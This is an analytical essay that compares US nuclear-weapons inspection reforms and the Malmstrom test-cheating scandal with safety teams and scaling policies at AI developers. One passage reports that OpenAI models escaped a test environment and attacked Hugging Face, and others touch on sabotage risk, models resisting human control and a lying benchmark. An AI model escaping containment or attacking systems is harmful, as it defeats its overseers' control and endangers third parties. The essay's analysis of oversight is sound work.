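1. Keep the overlapping inspections but hold them every three years.
2. Make the agency's inspections fully independent, replacing every other surety inspection.
3. Have the agency assess the Air Force team at every surety inspection, and inspect units itself only where the Chairman has a particular concern.
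4. Combine the second and third options.

It chose the third option, with the agency's reports going to the major command, the heads of the service and the Chairman. The second would have produced more objective ratings but done little to improve ordinary surety inspections. Schlesinger's second report, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission*, went further and proposed that the agency stop rating units.

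There is a good case for this, because having two teams grade the same task had led to arguments and little improvement. But it would also have removed the second set of grades, from which the Board learned that five units might have deserved to fail. None of the four options would have let the stricter rating stand when the two teams disagreed.

The Board also insisted that inspections belong to the senior commander responsible for the unit's mission. It was cautious about an Air Force plan for one central inspection team because units take findings seriously when their own commander stands behind them. But that commander has a conflict of interest, since he looks bad when his units fail. Outside review of the inspectors reduces this conflict, provided someone above the commander reads the results. Audits of AI companies have a similar conflict when the company chooses the auditor.

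The Board wanted the strategic wings to undergo a combined surety and readiness inspection at least every 18 months. Crews would prepare the force under realistic time pressure while both inspection teams watched the same work, which would limit the extra burden. But more inspection can also do harm, and in 2011 Kristensen wrote that the Air Force's inspection system had "gone amok".

### The Navy's inspections

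The Board left the Navy's system almost unchanged. The Navy inspected each ballistic-missile submarine crew separately, with 12 to 15 inspectors over three or four days. It inspected 20 crews every 15 months, although the Board's study gives 18 months in one place. A separate readiness evaluation normally began at the end of a patrol.

Two Navy practices avoided problems that the Air Force had. Inspectors had to cite the specific instruction or manual that the crew had violated for each fault they reported, which left less room for argument. The independent inspectors also agreed beforehand to examine different areas from the Navy team, and all findings went into a single report, so nobody could ignore the outsiders' findings by pointing to a more favorable report on the same work.

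People of every rank from seaman to commanding officer told the Board that the inspections were effective and the inspectors well qualified. The Board's only significant request was that serious findings go to the head of the Navy, because formal reports stopped at the commander of the submarine force. Schlesinger's second report also approved of the Navy's inspections of submarines and shore bases, but found that the Navy did not adequately inspect an air wing that supported nuclear command and control.

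This praise of the Navy rests on less evidence than the criticism of the Air Force. The Board looked at the Navy in less depth because nobody had expressed dissatisfaction with its inspections, and it published no pass rates for submarine crews. Requiring a citation for every fault keeps inspectors from inventing standards, but an inspector who noticed that a useful check had been dropped from the manual would have nothing to cite.

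## Follow-up reviews of the nuclear reforms

The years after 2008 were a fairly good test of what an organization can do about safety drift once it has admitted the problem. The Air Force had a detailed diagnosis, new leaders and a defense secretary who was watching. Reviewers also returned several times to check on the reforms.

### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force moved all its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles into the new Global Strike Command. In November 2008 it opened its headquarters office for nuclear matters, whose head reported directly to the Chief of Staff. It also made its Nuclear Weapons Center in New Mexico responsible for storing and maintaining the weapons at the bomber and missile bases.

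The rank of the officer focused on the nuclear mission in the bombers' command therefore rose from colonel to three-star general. But people at the bases noticed that almost every other major command had a four-star general.

The Air Force also inspected its nuclear units far more. The Defense Science Board's 2011 review listed eight kinds of inspection or evaluation, plus two kinds of "assistance visit" that had turned into inspections. One of these visits came six months before each surety inspection. Several commanders thought its real purpose was to spare headquarters staff the embarrassment of seeing a unit fail.

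### Discipline returns

Welch's panel did the work for that review between August and November 2010. It visited four of the six bomber and missile wings and spoke with the commanders of the other two. It found the crews, with few exceptions, disciplined and professional again. Almost everyone in the nuclear units welcomed the new command. The panel put the risk of another unauthorized weapons transfer at "near zero" as long as leaders kept paying attention and giving clear direction. That estimate was the panel's judgment rather than a measured rate, and leaders' attention had lapsed before.

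The panel thought that heavy inspection had helped restore discipline but was now doing harm. Some people at headquarters wanted to continue it until they had restored a zero-defect culture. Crews took it as a sign that their leaders did not trust them, and satisfying surety inspectors had begun to compete with being ready for the mission. According to Kristensen's summary of the findings, units had neither the time nor the resources to correct the faults inspectors found. Some units in Europe with fewer than 150 people received 80 to 90 inspectors at a time. The panel recommended a gradual return to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months.

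The reorganization had also given the Nuclear Weapons Center control of weapons storage. This made sense while the wings belonged to commands with other priorities, but no longer did once Global Strike Command existed. Wing commanders were not accountable for looking after the weapons their missions depended on, and a munitions squadron had to go up through four levels to reach someone who could get its equipment fixed. The panel saw no conflict between squadrons and wings, but it wanted the squadrons back under the wing commanders. The Air Force soon announced plans to transfer them to Global Strike Command.

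Support for the crews had improved much less than discipline had. One senior sergeant complained that headquarters had been "admiring problems for two years" and that his people had lived with those problems for ten.

### The zeal for perfection

The panel reviewed the nuclear forces again in the second half of 2012. In its report, which the Defense Science Board published in April 2013, it called them "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission". Morale had improved since 2010 and outside inspections had become less frequent. The Air Force was also starting to rely more on commanders' own inspections of their units, as the Board had wanted since 2008.

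Much of the report, though, is about what the panel called a "zeal for perfection". In Europe, crews service nuclear bombs inside special trucks fitted with a hoist. The bolts holding the hoist ended flush with their nuts, although the specification required two threads to show. The trucks had been like this for 22 years without trouble when the Air Force's European command banned the hoist. Crews then had to bring bombs in with a forklift and move the 200-pound tail sections by hand, which the panel considered far more dangerous.

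Twenty-two years without trouble shouldn't have been enough to decide the question, since similar evidence had misled NASA's engineers. But the ban replaced one risk with another, and apparently nobody with the authority to lift it had compared the two. The panel thought someone should have resolved the question within days.

Maintenance of missile warheads had a similar problem. If a crew found a mark or scratch that the manual did not cover, it had to stop, send the warhead back to storage, ask engineers for a decision and prepare another warhead. Over two years, crews stopped work 25 times for the same type of defect on the same type of component. The engineers found it harmless every time, but nobody changed the manual. Each stop delayed the work and also required extra handling of nuclear components, which added safety risk.

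The manuals were often poor. Users found 66 errors in a major change to the instructions for loading weapons and tying them down. When they reported this, they were told to fill in a separate form for each error, and each form could take two years to get an answer. Users could also face severe consequences for a harmless mistake.

The panel's harshest criticism was of the Personnel Reliability Program, which is meant to ensure that people with access to nuclear weapons are fit for the work. Many officers and enlisted people saw it as a huge exercise in record keeping. Inspectors largely ignored how well people did their jobs, but at one base they recorded a major finding because some red stickers measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. Someone who went to a dentist off the base for a filling was suspended from nuclear duties and could wait three to five days to be reinstated.

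The Pentagon's own rules required much less than this. Lower headquarters and units had added the rest, mostly to protect themselves from criticism. This was a kind of drift toward more checking, and it used up time that people needed for nuclear work.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014, nine months after the panel's favorable verdict, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. The first count was 34 officers. By the end of the month it was 92, almost half the launch officers at the base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal*. At that point, investigators suspected about 40 of cheating and thought the rest had probably known about it and kept quiet.

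*Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) gave the final figures in March. A total of 100 officers had come under investigation. The commander's investigation examined 88 cases and substantiated 79, including those of officers who only knew about the cheating. Messages on the officers' phones suggested that the cheating had gone on from November 2011 to November 2013. Four officers at the center of it sent answers by text message, and one text included a photograph of a classified answer. The Air Force removed nine leaders at the base, and the wing commander resigned, though none of them had taken part in the cheating.

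Officers needed 90 percent to pass the tests but felt they had to score 100. Their commanders sometimes decided whom to promote by test scores alone. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass and they had cheated to get perfect scores.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. Launch officers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. An officer who knows the job well enough to have a 98 percent chance of answering any question correctly will pass more than 99 percent of his tests. But he will get the perfect scores his commander wants on all three tests in only about one month in six (0.98 to the 90th power is about 0.16).

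After the announcement, almost the entire missile force took a new test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* that 95.6 percent of the 472 officers passed, in line with historical averages. This suggests that most launch officers could pass without cheating, though it doesn't show how the accused officers would have done.

### A few officers or a custom

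Wilson's two explanations for the cheating are hard to reconcile. He blamed a culture that demanded perfection, but also said the cheating would probably not have happened without the four officers at the center, three of whom were under investigation for drugs.

The evidence mostly favors the first explanation. About 60 percent of the missile officers who answered the investigators' survey agreed, at least to some extent, that their squadron leaders knew of improper behavior, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. "Improper behavior" is vague, but one crew member said that cheating had gone on for years while leaders pretended it wasn't happening. Investigators also found evidence that instructors at the missile school in California had led students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases. About three-quarters of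 the accused were lieutenants, who probably adopted an existing custom when they arrived.

Bomber crews had picked up shortcuts in much the same way before 2007. Investigators wrote that leaders' mixed messages had blurred the line between "acceptable help and unacceptable cheating".

The Air Force said it found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but its evidence was weak. Investigators spoke with leaders and groups of crew members there, and Wilson had every launch officer asked whether they knew of any compromised tests. Nobody searched phones at those bases, because no message led investigators there. An officer who said yes would have given a reason to disqualify himself or a colleague from nuclear duty.

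### How the reviewers missed it

The cheating had been going on for at least nine months when Welch's panel began its 2012 visits, which included Malmstrom. The panel's members knew the nuclear force as well as anyone, and people at the bases talked to them freely. They gathered detailed complaints about trucks, trailers and dental appointments, but nothing about the tests.

One likely reason is that people readily tell a visitor about a broken trailer that is someone else's fault, but are much less likely to mention a habit that could end their own careers. The panel was also there to examine daily operations and how well the Air Force supported them, so it had little reason to look closely at test results. Even if it had, unusually high scores might not have alarmed it.

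Criminal investigators, not the people overseeing the missile force, came across the cheating while searching phones in a separate drug case. Like the storage logs at Minot, the messages they found were not written for an inspector.

The panel described much of the pressure behind the cheating but missed how people were coping with it. It reported the fear of mistakes and the severe penalties for them, and warned that crews could not endure the stress indefinitely. Its favorable summary made these warnings easy to overlook, much as the Blue Ribbon Review's summary had in 2008. *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014) reported that General Mark Welsh, the Air Force's Chief of Staff, emailed other generals after a briefing from Welch to say that nothing suggested a "larger, hidden problem". A spokeswoman for Welsh later said he had understood the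 review to be mainly about organization, not personnel and attitudes.

In April 2013, the month the report came out, the Air Force suspended 19 launch officers at Minot, and an officer there described "rot" in the missile unit. Malmstrom failed an inspection in August. The panel had finished gathering information in December 2012, so it can't be blamed for missing these events, but Air Force leaders knew about them and had the report.

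The scandal also shows that level of focus is a limited measure. By 2011 the missile wings belonged to a command devoted almost entirely to nuclear forces, and they got plenty of attention from above. But much of that attention was testing and inspection, which gave people more reasons to hide their weaknesses.

### Perfection and concealment

Wilson said that a "marked fear of failure" had kept people from identifying and working on their weaknesses. When a commander demands perfect scores and officers share answers to get them, he learns very little from the scores about what his crews know, and less than if he had accepted imperfect ones.

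The Navy had a similar scandal at about the same time, among sailors at its nuclear propulsion school in Charleston, South Carolina. Welch and Harvey, a retired admiral, led a 2014 review for the Department of Defense, which found that the two cases had much in common although the organizations were very different. Sailors had to pass the Charleston exam to be promoted to chief petty officer, and some had moved their families and bought homes there to pursue the qualification. Elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force, sailors said that examiners made tests harder if too many people passed, so that outsiders wouldn't consider the tests too easy.

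The Navy had not gone through the Air Force's reforms, so the Charleston case strengthens the argument that this kind of testing encourages cheating and weakens any claim that the reforms alone caused the trouble at Malmstrom. Some crew members said the cheating at Malmstrom began long before 2011, and they may be right, because 2011 is only the date of the earliest evidence on the phones. The heavier inspection after 2007 probably added to the pressure, but nobody has shown that it started the cheating. Officers facing punishment also had an interest in blaming the system.

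Global Strike Command stopped recording scores and began grading the tests only as pass or fail. This removes the reason to cheat for anyone who can comfortably score 90 percent, though not for the few who might fail. The command also planned to judge crews more by watching them at work.

### The two reviews of 2014

Welch and Harvey's review covered much more than the cheating. Choosing Welch again was questionable because he had signed the 2013 report, but Harvey had not worked on the earlier reviews. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defense, led the Pentagon's internal review with Rear Admiral Peter Fanta and a senior enlisted soldier.

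Welch and Harvey now wrote that the forces were still doing their job but had used up any spare capacity. They blamed leaders for letting "a climate of fear" develop, and described a demand for "micro-perfection" that increased the overall risk to the mission. Commanders who wanted to avoid criticism added a procedure after every error, and following all the procedures left less time for the things that mattered. Squadron and group commanders were making decisions that a lieutenant or captain at a missile site should have made, as Wilson also acknowledged.

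In 2013, inspections and similar activities still took up more than 100 days at the Minot missile wing. There were 32 of them, including the wing's own exercises to prepare for outside inspectors. By then the Pentagon had removed most of the excessive demands from its rules for the reliability program, but Welch and Harvey found no commander who had ended the old practices. Most commanders admitted that they kept them as protection against inspectors.

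The reviewers also found what they called a "say-do gap". Leaders said the nuclear mission came first, but crews saw worn-out equipment and too few qualified people. Some maintenance teams took extra test sets to remote missile sites, hoping one would work. Some repair requests from the underground launch centers were more than five years old.

Senior leaders could easily miss this because the usual figures looked fine. Submarines were on patrol, missiles were on alert and units reported being fully staffed. One such unit had only 40 percent of its authorized experienced technicians and 140 percent of its authorized beginners. Crews worked long hours to compensate, which kept results good and hid the problem.

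Creedon and Fanta's report remains classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* divides the problems they found into three groups:

- Old problems that people reported less and less because nobody fixed them.
- Problems that leaders had tried to fix, making them worse or creating new ones.
- Problems that everyone in the field knew about but that never reached leaders.

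The first of these is a particular problem for anyone who tracks safety by counting reports, because the number of complaints can fall either when conditions improve or when people give up complaining.

Both sides of the older dispute about whether discipline can last could cite this record. The Air Force restored careful weapons handling within about three years, but bad news still didn't reach its leaders, as Sagan would have expected.

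The Navy's record also looks less reassuring than it did in 2008. Welch and Harvey still preferred its organization to the Air Force's, but they found surprisingly similar attitudes and problems in both services. A clear chain of responsibility had helped the Navy, but it shared the Air Force's obsession with inspections. A missile maintenance unit at the submarine base in Bangor, Washington, had recorded 100 outside inspections in a year.

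As in 2008, it is hard to know how much the force had declined and how much the reviewers had become stricter after a scandal. Many of the complaints about inspections and equipment in the 2014 report were already in the 2011 and 2013 reports, so the conclusions had changed more than the evidence.

### What happened to the recommendations

Hagel said in the Department of Defense's *Statement on the Nuclear Enterprise Review & Reforms* that the root cause was a lack of sustained focus, attention and resources. The earlier reforms were meant to fix this. Welch and Harvey thought those reforms had helped somewhat, but that attention had soon faded.

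Hagel allowed the Air Force to put a four-star general in charge of Global Strike Command and a three-star general in charge of the nuclear office at its headquarters. The Air Force added more than 1,100 posts to the command's forces and moved over $300 million to urgent needs over two years. These steps partly closed the gap between what leaders said about the nuclear mission and the support they gave it.

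The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009) examined whether the Air Force was carrying out the earlier reforms, partly because two senators had asked. Hagel later complained that nobody had checked whether the changes were effective. He set up a group of senior leaders to oversee the work and had the Pentagon's cost and program analysts track both the actions and their results.

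The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then reviewed progress for several years. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) counted 175 recommendations from the two reviews and a related memorandum by the head of Strategic Command. The Pentagon had split these into 247 actions, one for each organization responsible for a recommendation. By May 2021, almost seven years after the reviews, it had closed 165 of the actions, or two-thirds.

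Only nine of those closures had come since the auditors' report of March 2020. At that pace, closing the remaining 82 would take about another decade, though 11 needed only final approval and the pandemic had made meetings less frequent.

Recommendations can be closed before the problems behind them are solved. The Pentagon had planned to judge many of the changes by surveys of morale and working conditions, but the auditors found the survey data unreliable because of entry errors, missing data and low response rates. The responsible working group had never reconsidered whether to use the surveys. In a separate review of nuclear command and communications systems, officials proposed closing four recommendations because work on the issues would continue through normal Pentagon processes, not because all the problems had been solved.

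The oversight group lasted just over six years, until the Pentagon replaced it with a new body in January 2021. GAO found that the Pentagon had not defined the new body's specific roles or how it would communicate with other oversight groups. The change had a sensible reason, since the new body grew out of quarterly meetings that gave nuclear issues more regular time with senior leaders than the old group had. The Pentagon agreed to define the new body's responsibilities and find a way to monitor the long-standing problems.

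## Safety teams, reporting lines and written rules at AI developers

The Defense Science Board traced much of the decline in the Air Force's handling of nuclear weapons by examining job titles and rulebooks. Outsiders can try to study frontier AI developers in the same way, because the developers publish their safety frameworks and the press often reports their reorganizations. But outsiders' knowledge of OpenAI's structure comes mostly from leaked memos, spokespeople and former employees.

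### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI's head of trust and safety stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). One team, Safety Systems, was to work on deploying models safely, and it still existed in mid-2026. The table shows the other two teams and two more that OpenAI set up separately. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.

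| Team | Purpose | Began | Ended | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks | October 2023 | Disputed | Subject leads under the head of safety |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | By 2024 | October 2024 | Other teams |
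| Mission Alignment | Helping staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission | September 2024 | February 2026 | Research and product teams |

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of an abandoned commitment. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power and planned a breakthrough within four years (Miao, 2026, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*). The team lasted ten months. When co-leader Jan Leike left, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (*OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*). OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so the closure doesn't show how much of the research stopped.

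The other two closures probably mattered less. AGI Readiness gave advice and had no power over releases. OpenAI dissolved it when its head, Miles Brundage, left.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had little in common with Superalignment beyond the word "alignment", although Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* treats it as the apparent successor. OpenAI called Mission Alignment "a support function", and it had six or seven people, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. It may have helped keep the company true to its mission, but it was not a large research group working on how to control advanced AI.

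### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems at OpenAI since 2024, told colleagues that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had just reorganized the safety teams to report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

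Some commentators counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, depending on whom they included. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the number of departures matters less than the new reporting line, from Glaese to Chen. That seems right, because people leave for many reasons and can be replaced, while a reporting line affects every later disagreement.

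It is hard to say whether the most senior person at OpenAI working mainly on safety is more or less senior since the merger, because Glaese's title fits a job that is mostly safety or mostly research. If Glaese works mostly on safety, that person is now a vice president. Otherwise it is Jain, who is two steps below the chief research officer.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

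The outlets then disagreed about what to correct. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) added the denial above the original article, which was left unchanged. The Next Web admitted in the update that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of work by subject.

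The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as a team. Three groups of specialists with one boss could be a restructured team or what is left of a team that was split up. Nobody has published evidence that people lost their jobs or that OpenAI stopped any tests.

It matters more whether all of preparedness is still someone's main job. It was presumably Scandinaro's. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture, but Jain might have it, along with responsibility for the rest of OpenAI's safety work. This is still better than the Pentagon in 2008, when no office was responsible for the whole nuclear mission.

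Part of the change began earlier than the headlines suggested. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from 2025, quotes a spokesperson as saying that several teams already shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had removed the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and the next, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by the time of the article. The company did not publicly announce either change. Counting Scandinaro, at least three people had left the post in about two years. That rate of turnover makes it hard to build up a testing program or remember why its rules exist.

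The timing looked bad because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face weeks earlier. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Engadget reported that chief executive Sam Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that co-founder Greg Brockman was spending more time with customers and wanted to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

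This is fairly good evidence that leaders' attention was moving toward business. It doesn't show that the attention was taken from safety, since OpenAI also closed projects such as its video app Sora. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. If that was true of the safety leaders too, their exits would be a weaker sign of neglect.

### Inside model development or outside it

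In a memo that WIRED obtained, Chen justified the merger partly by saying that the company was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also wanted safety staff to take part earlier and more directly in important decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a serious argument for putting research and safety under one vice president. If reviewers need three weeks to test a model but first see it two weeks before launch, they must either delay the launch or approve a model they haven't finished testing. Reviewers who join when training begins can test early versions and ask for changes while those are still easy to make. The Defense Science Board wanted nuclear units to inspect themselves for a similar reason. A vice president in charge of both functions can also order researchers to wait, whereas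 the head of a separate safety team may only be able to ask.

But early access helps most when everyone agrees about how to handle a problem, and a separate unit is meant for cases where they disagree. If Jain wanted to stop a release and the research staff wanted to go ahead, Glaese would hear both sides and could settle the matter before anyone more senior knew about it. Vaughan found something like this at NASA, where senior reviewers relied on the project groups' analysis and safety staff lacked independence.

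The two arrangements therefore address different failures, and a company could have both. Most safety staff could work alongside the people training the models, while a smaller group with its own budget reported directly to the board and had the power to stop a release. The smaller group would need the means to run its own tests, or it would depend on the other safety staff for all its information.

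Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team studies severe harms from more advanced AI, while a different team handles the safety training of current Gemini models, according to Miao. Both belong to one safety department. Separating the teams may protect long-term research from product deadlines, but it doesn't determine who can block a launch.

No study has compared safety outcomes at companies with the two arrangements. The Navy's record is a partial guide. A clear chain of responsibility helped the Navy keep its standards better than the Air Force did, but didn't prevent obsessive inspection.

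### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Early versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied sets of safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can choose most of Anthropic's directors. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has the model.

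| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Carry out the company's own plans whatever rivals do; recommend stricter measures for the whole industry | Weaker |
| Missing safeguards | Use stopgaps of equal strength; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of models at least as capable | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
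| Security once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, protection against theft by states | Complete ambitious security research projects; recommend roughly the old level for the industry | Weaker |
| Emergency exercises | Rehearse responses such as pausing training or handling a security breach | No such clause | Dropped |
| Security staff | Expect to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees | No figure | Dropped |
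| Notice to the US government | Required when a model needs more than the basic safeguards | No such clause | Dropped |
| Board and Trust | Executives inform both before going ahead | Executives inform both after approving a risk report, but need their approval if the case rests heavily on risks from rivals | Mixed |
| Safety goals | No separate public list | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" | Added |
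| Reports on risk | Summaries of tests and safeguards at deployment | A full risk report every three to six months, covering some models in internal use | Added |
| Outside review | Expert advice and a yearly check on procedures | The yearly check, plus public review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Stronger |
| Reports of rule-breaking | Anonymous reports to the officer in charge of the policy | A choice of recipients, including an executive outside that officer's chain, and quarterly updates to the board | Stronger |

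Anthropic dropped several commitments to act and added commitments to disclose information. Some of the dropped clauses may survive elsewhere, because the company said it would cover legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic may also still hold exercises, but the policy no longer requires them, and the Air Force's bomber units went years without readiness inspections before anyone saw the consequences.

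Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that lists of specific controls had proved too rigid for future models. It said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

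A critic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that the old policy had read as an unconditional commitment. The critic argued that Anthropic could have said so if it had always meant to act only when others did, and that the change was therefore "massive". The critic is mostly right about the main text, but a footnote in the 2025 version already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

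The footnote allowed Anthropic an exception after a triggering event. In 2026 Anthropic made the exception its general approach, while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Anthropic still promises to delay in only two narrow situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety. If there were five such competitors and each independently had a 70 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would provide it is only about 17 percent.

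Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic would answer that a pause would also do the least good then, which may be true, but every company in such a race would say the same.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a written case about the dangers of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder. The rewritten policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, and its new recommendations call for a safety argument as soon as serious sabotage is plausible, but the company now expects to meet that standard rather than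 guaranteeing it.

Later revisions restored some oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to ask for outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Any company can do that, and the clarification is much weaker than a promise to pause under stated conditions.

### Frameworks at other developers

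OpenAI had moved in a similar direction earlier, when it revised its December 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The revision also moved persuasion out of the framework's main risk categories and into other policies.

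Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. Within about a year, three leading developers had written into their frameworks that some of their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. Each had a reasonable argument for doing so, but its decision also gave the others a reason to do the same.

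Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's critical risk threshold and could not be made safer. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical limits for deployment. For example, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check a numerical limit more easily than a judgment about acceptable risk, but this one still allowed frequent lying.

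### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer also oversees the policy, reviews major contracts and handles reports of rule-breaking. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan had plenty of influence, but safety was not his only responsibility. On the "level of focus" measure, a less famous person with no other duties might have scored higher.

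The Trust and the board can act if they object to a decision, and the Trust has leverage through its power over board seats. But the policy requires their approval of a risk report only when Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its rivals are as dangerous. For an ordinary release, the executives decide and then inform the Trust and the board.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. The group's own leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". A new leader may notice things that the last one had stopped noticing, but someone who leaves after a year has little time to learn how the standard has changed over the past three years. Minot had a similar problem by 2007, when few people there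 remembered the old procedures.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's executives and can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. Google DeepMind assigns reviews of its response plans to internal councils, including one for AGI safety.

These bodies can all be useful, but they look about equally strong on paper, and telling them apart would require their records. Useful records would include how often a committee advised against a release and how often leaders overruled it. A committee that never objects might oversee a very careful company, or its members might have learned that objections rarely change decisions.

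### Announced and unannounced changes

Anthropic's revisions were mostly open. The company published each version, usually with a marked-up copy showing the changes, and gave its reasons. The February 2026 rewrite therefore counts as a decision under the test for safety drift, whether or not it was a good one. Its critics can see what changed and why.

The change log inside the policy covers only some of the changes in version 3.0. The entry consists of two sentences and a link to the announcement, and it does not mention that the clause on emergency exercises was removed.

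Anthropic's earlier, smaller revisions to its safety policy also look more like steps in a gradual change. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it. In May it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats its higher security standard had to cover, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

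Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from many people using an unprotected model, not from a few employees stealing one. The argument is plausible, but the company still met an easier standard than the one in force until the May revision. The board had to approve such changes after consulting the Trust, so they received more senior scrutiny than the procedural changes at the B-52 bases.

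OpenAI has been less open about its changes. It published its revised framework with an explanation, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the list of changes did not mention that the company no longer generally required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models. OpenAI replaced Mądry and Candela without announcing it, and the July 2026 merger became public through a leaked memo.

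The head of preparedness was the person most clearly responsible for testing for catastrophic risks. If outsiders learn of a vacancy only from reporters, they can't tell how long the post was empty or who did the work in the meantime. Companies don't announce most staff changes, so the lack of an announcement may be innocent.

### Written rules and daily practice

Written rules are an unreliable guide to what people do. At Minot, people stopped following the storage checks while the policy stayed the same, and people can also keep up a good habit after the rule behind it has gone. Job titles are little better as a guide, since the Air Force created a director of nuclear operations who had no authority over nuclear programs.

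In October 2024 Anthropic published a rare account of practice, a review of how well it had followed its own policy in the first year. It admitted four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities.
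- Its tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin.

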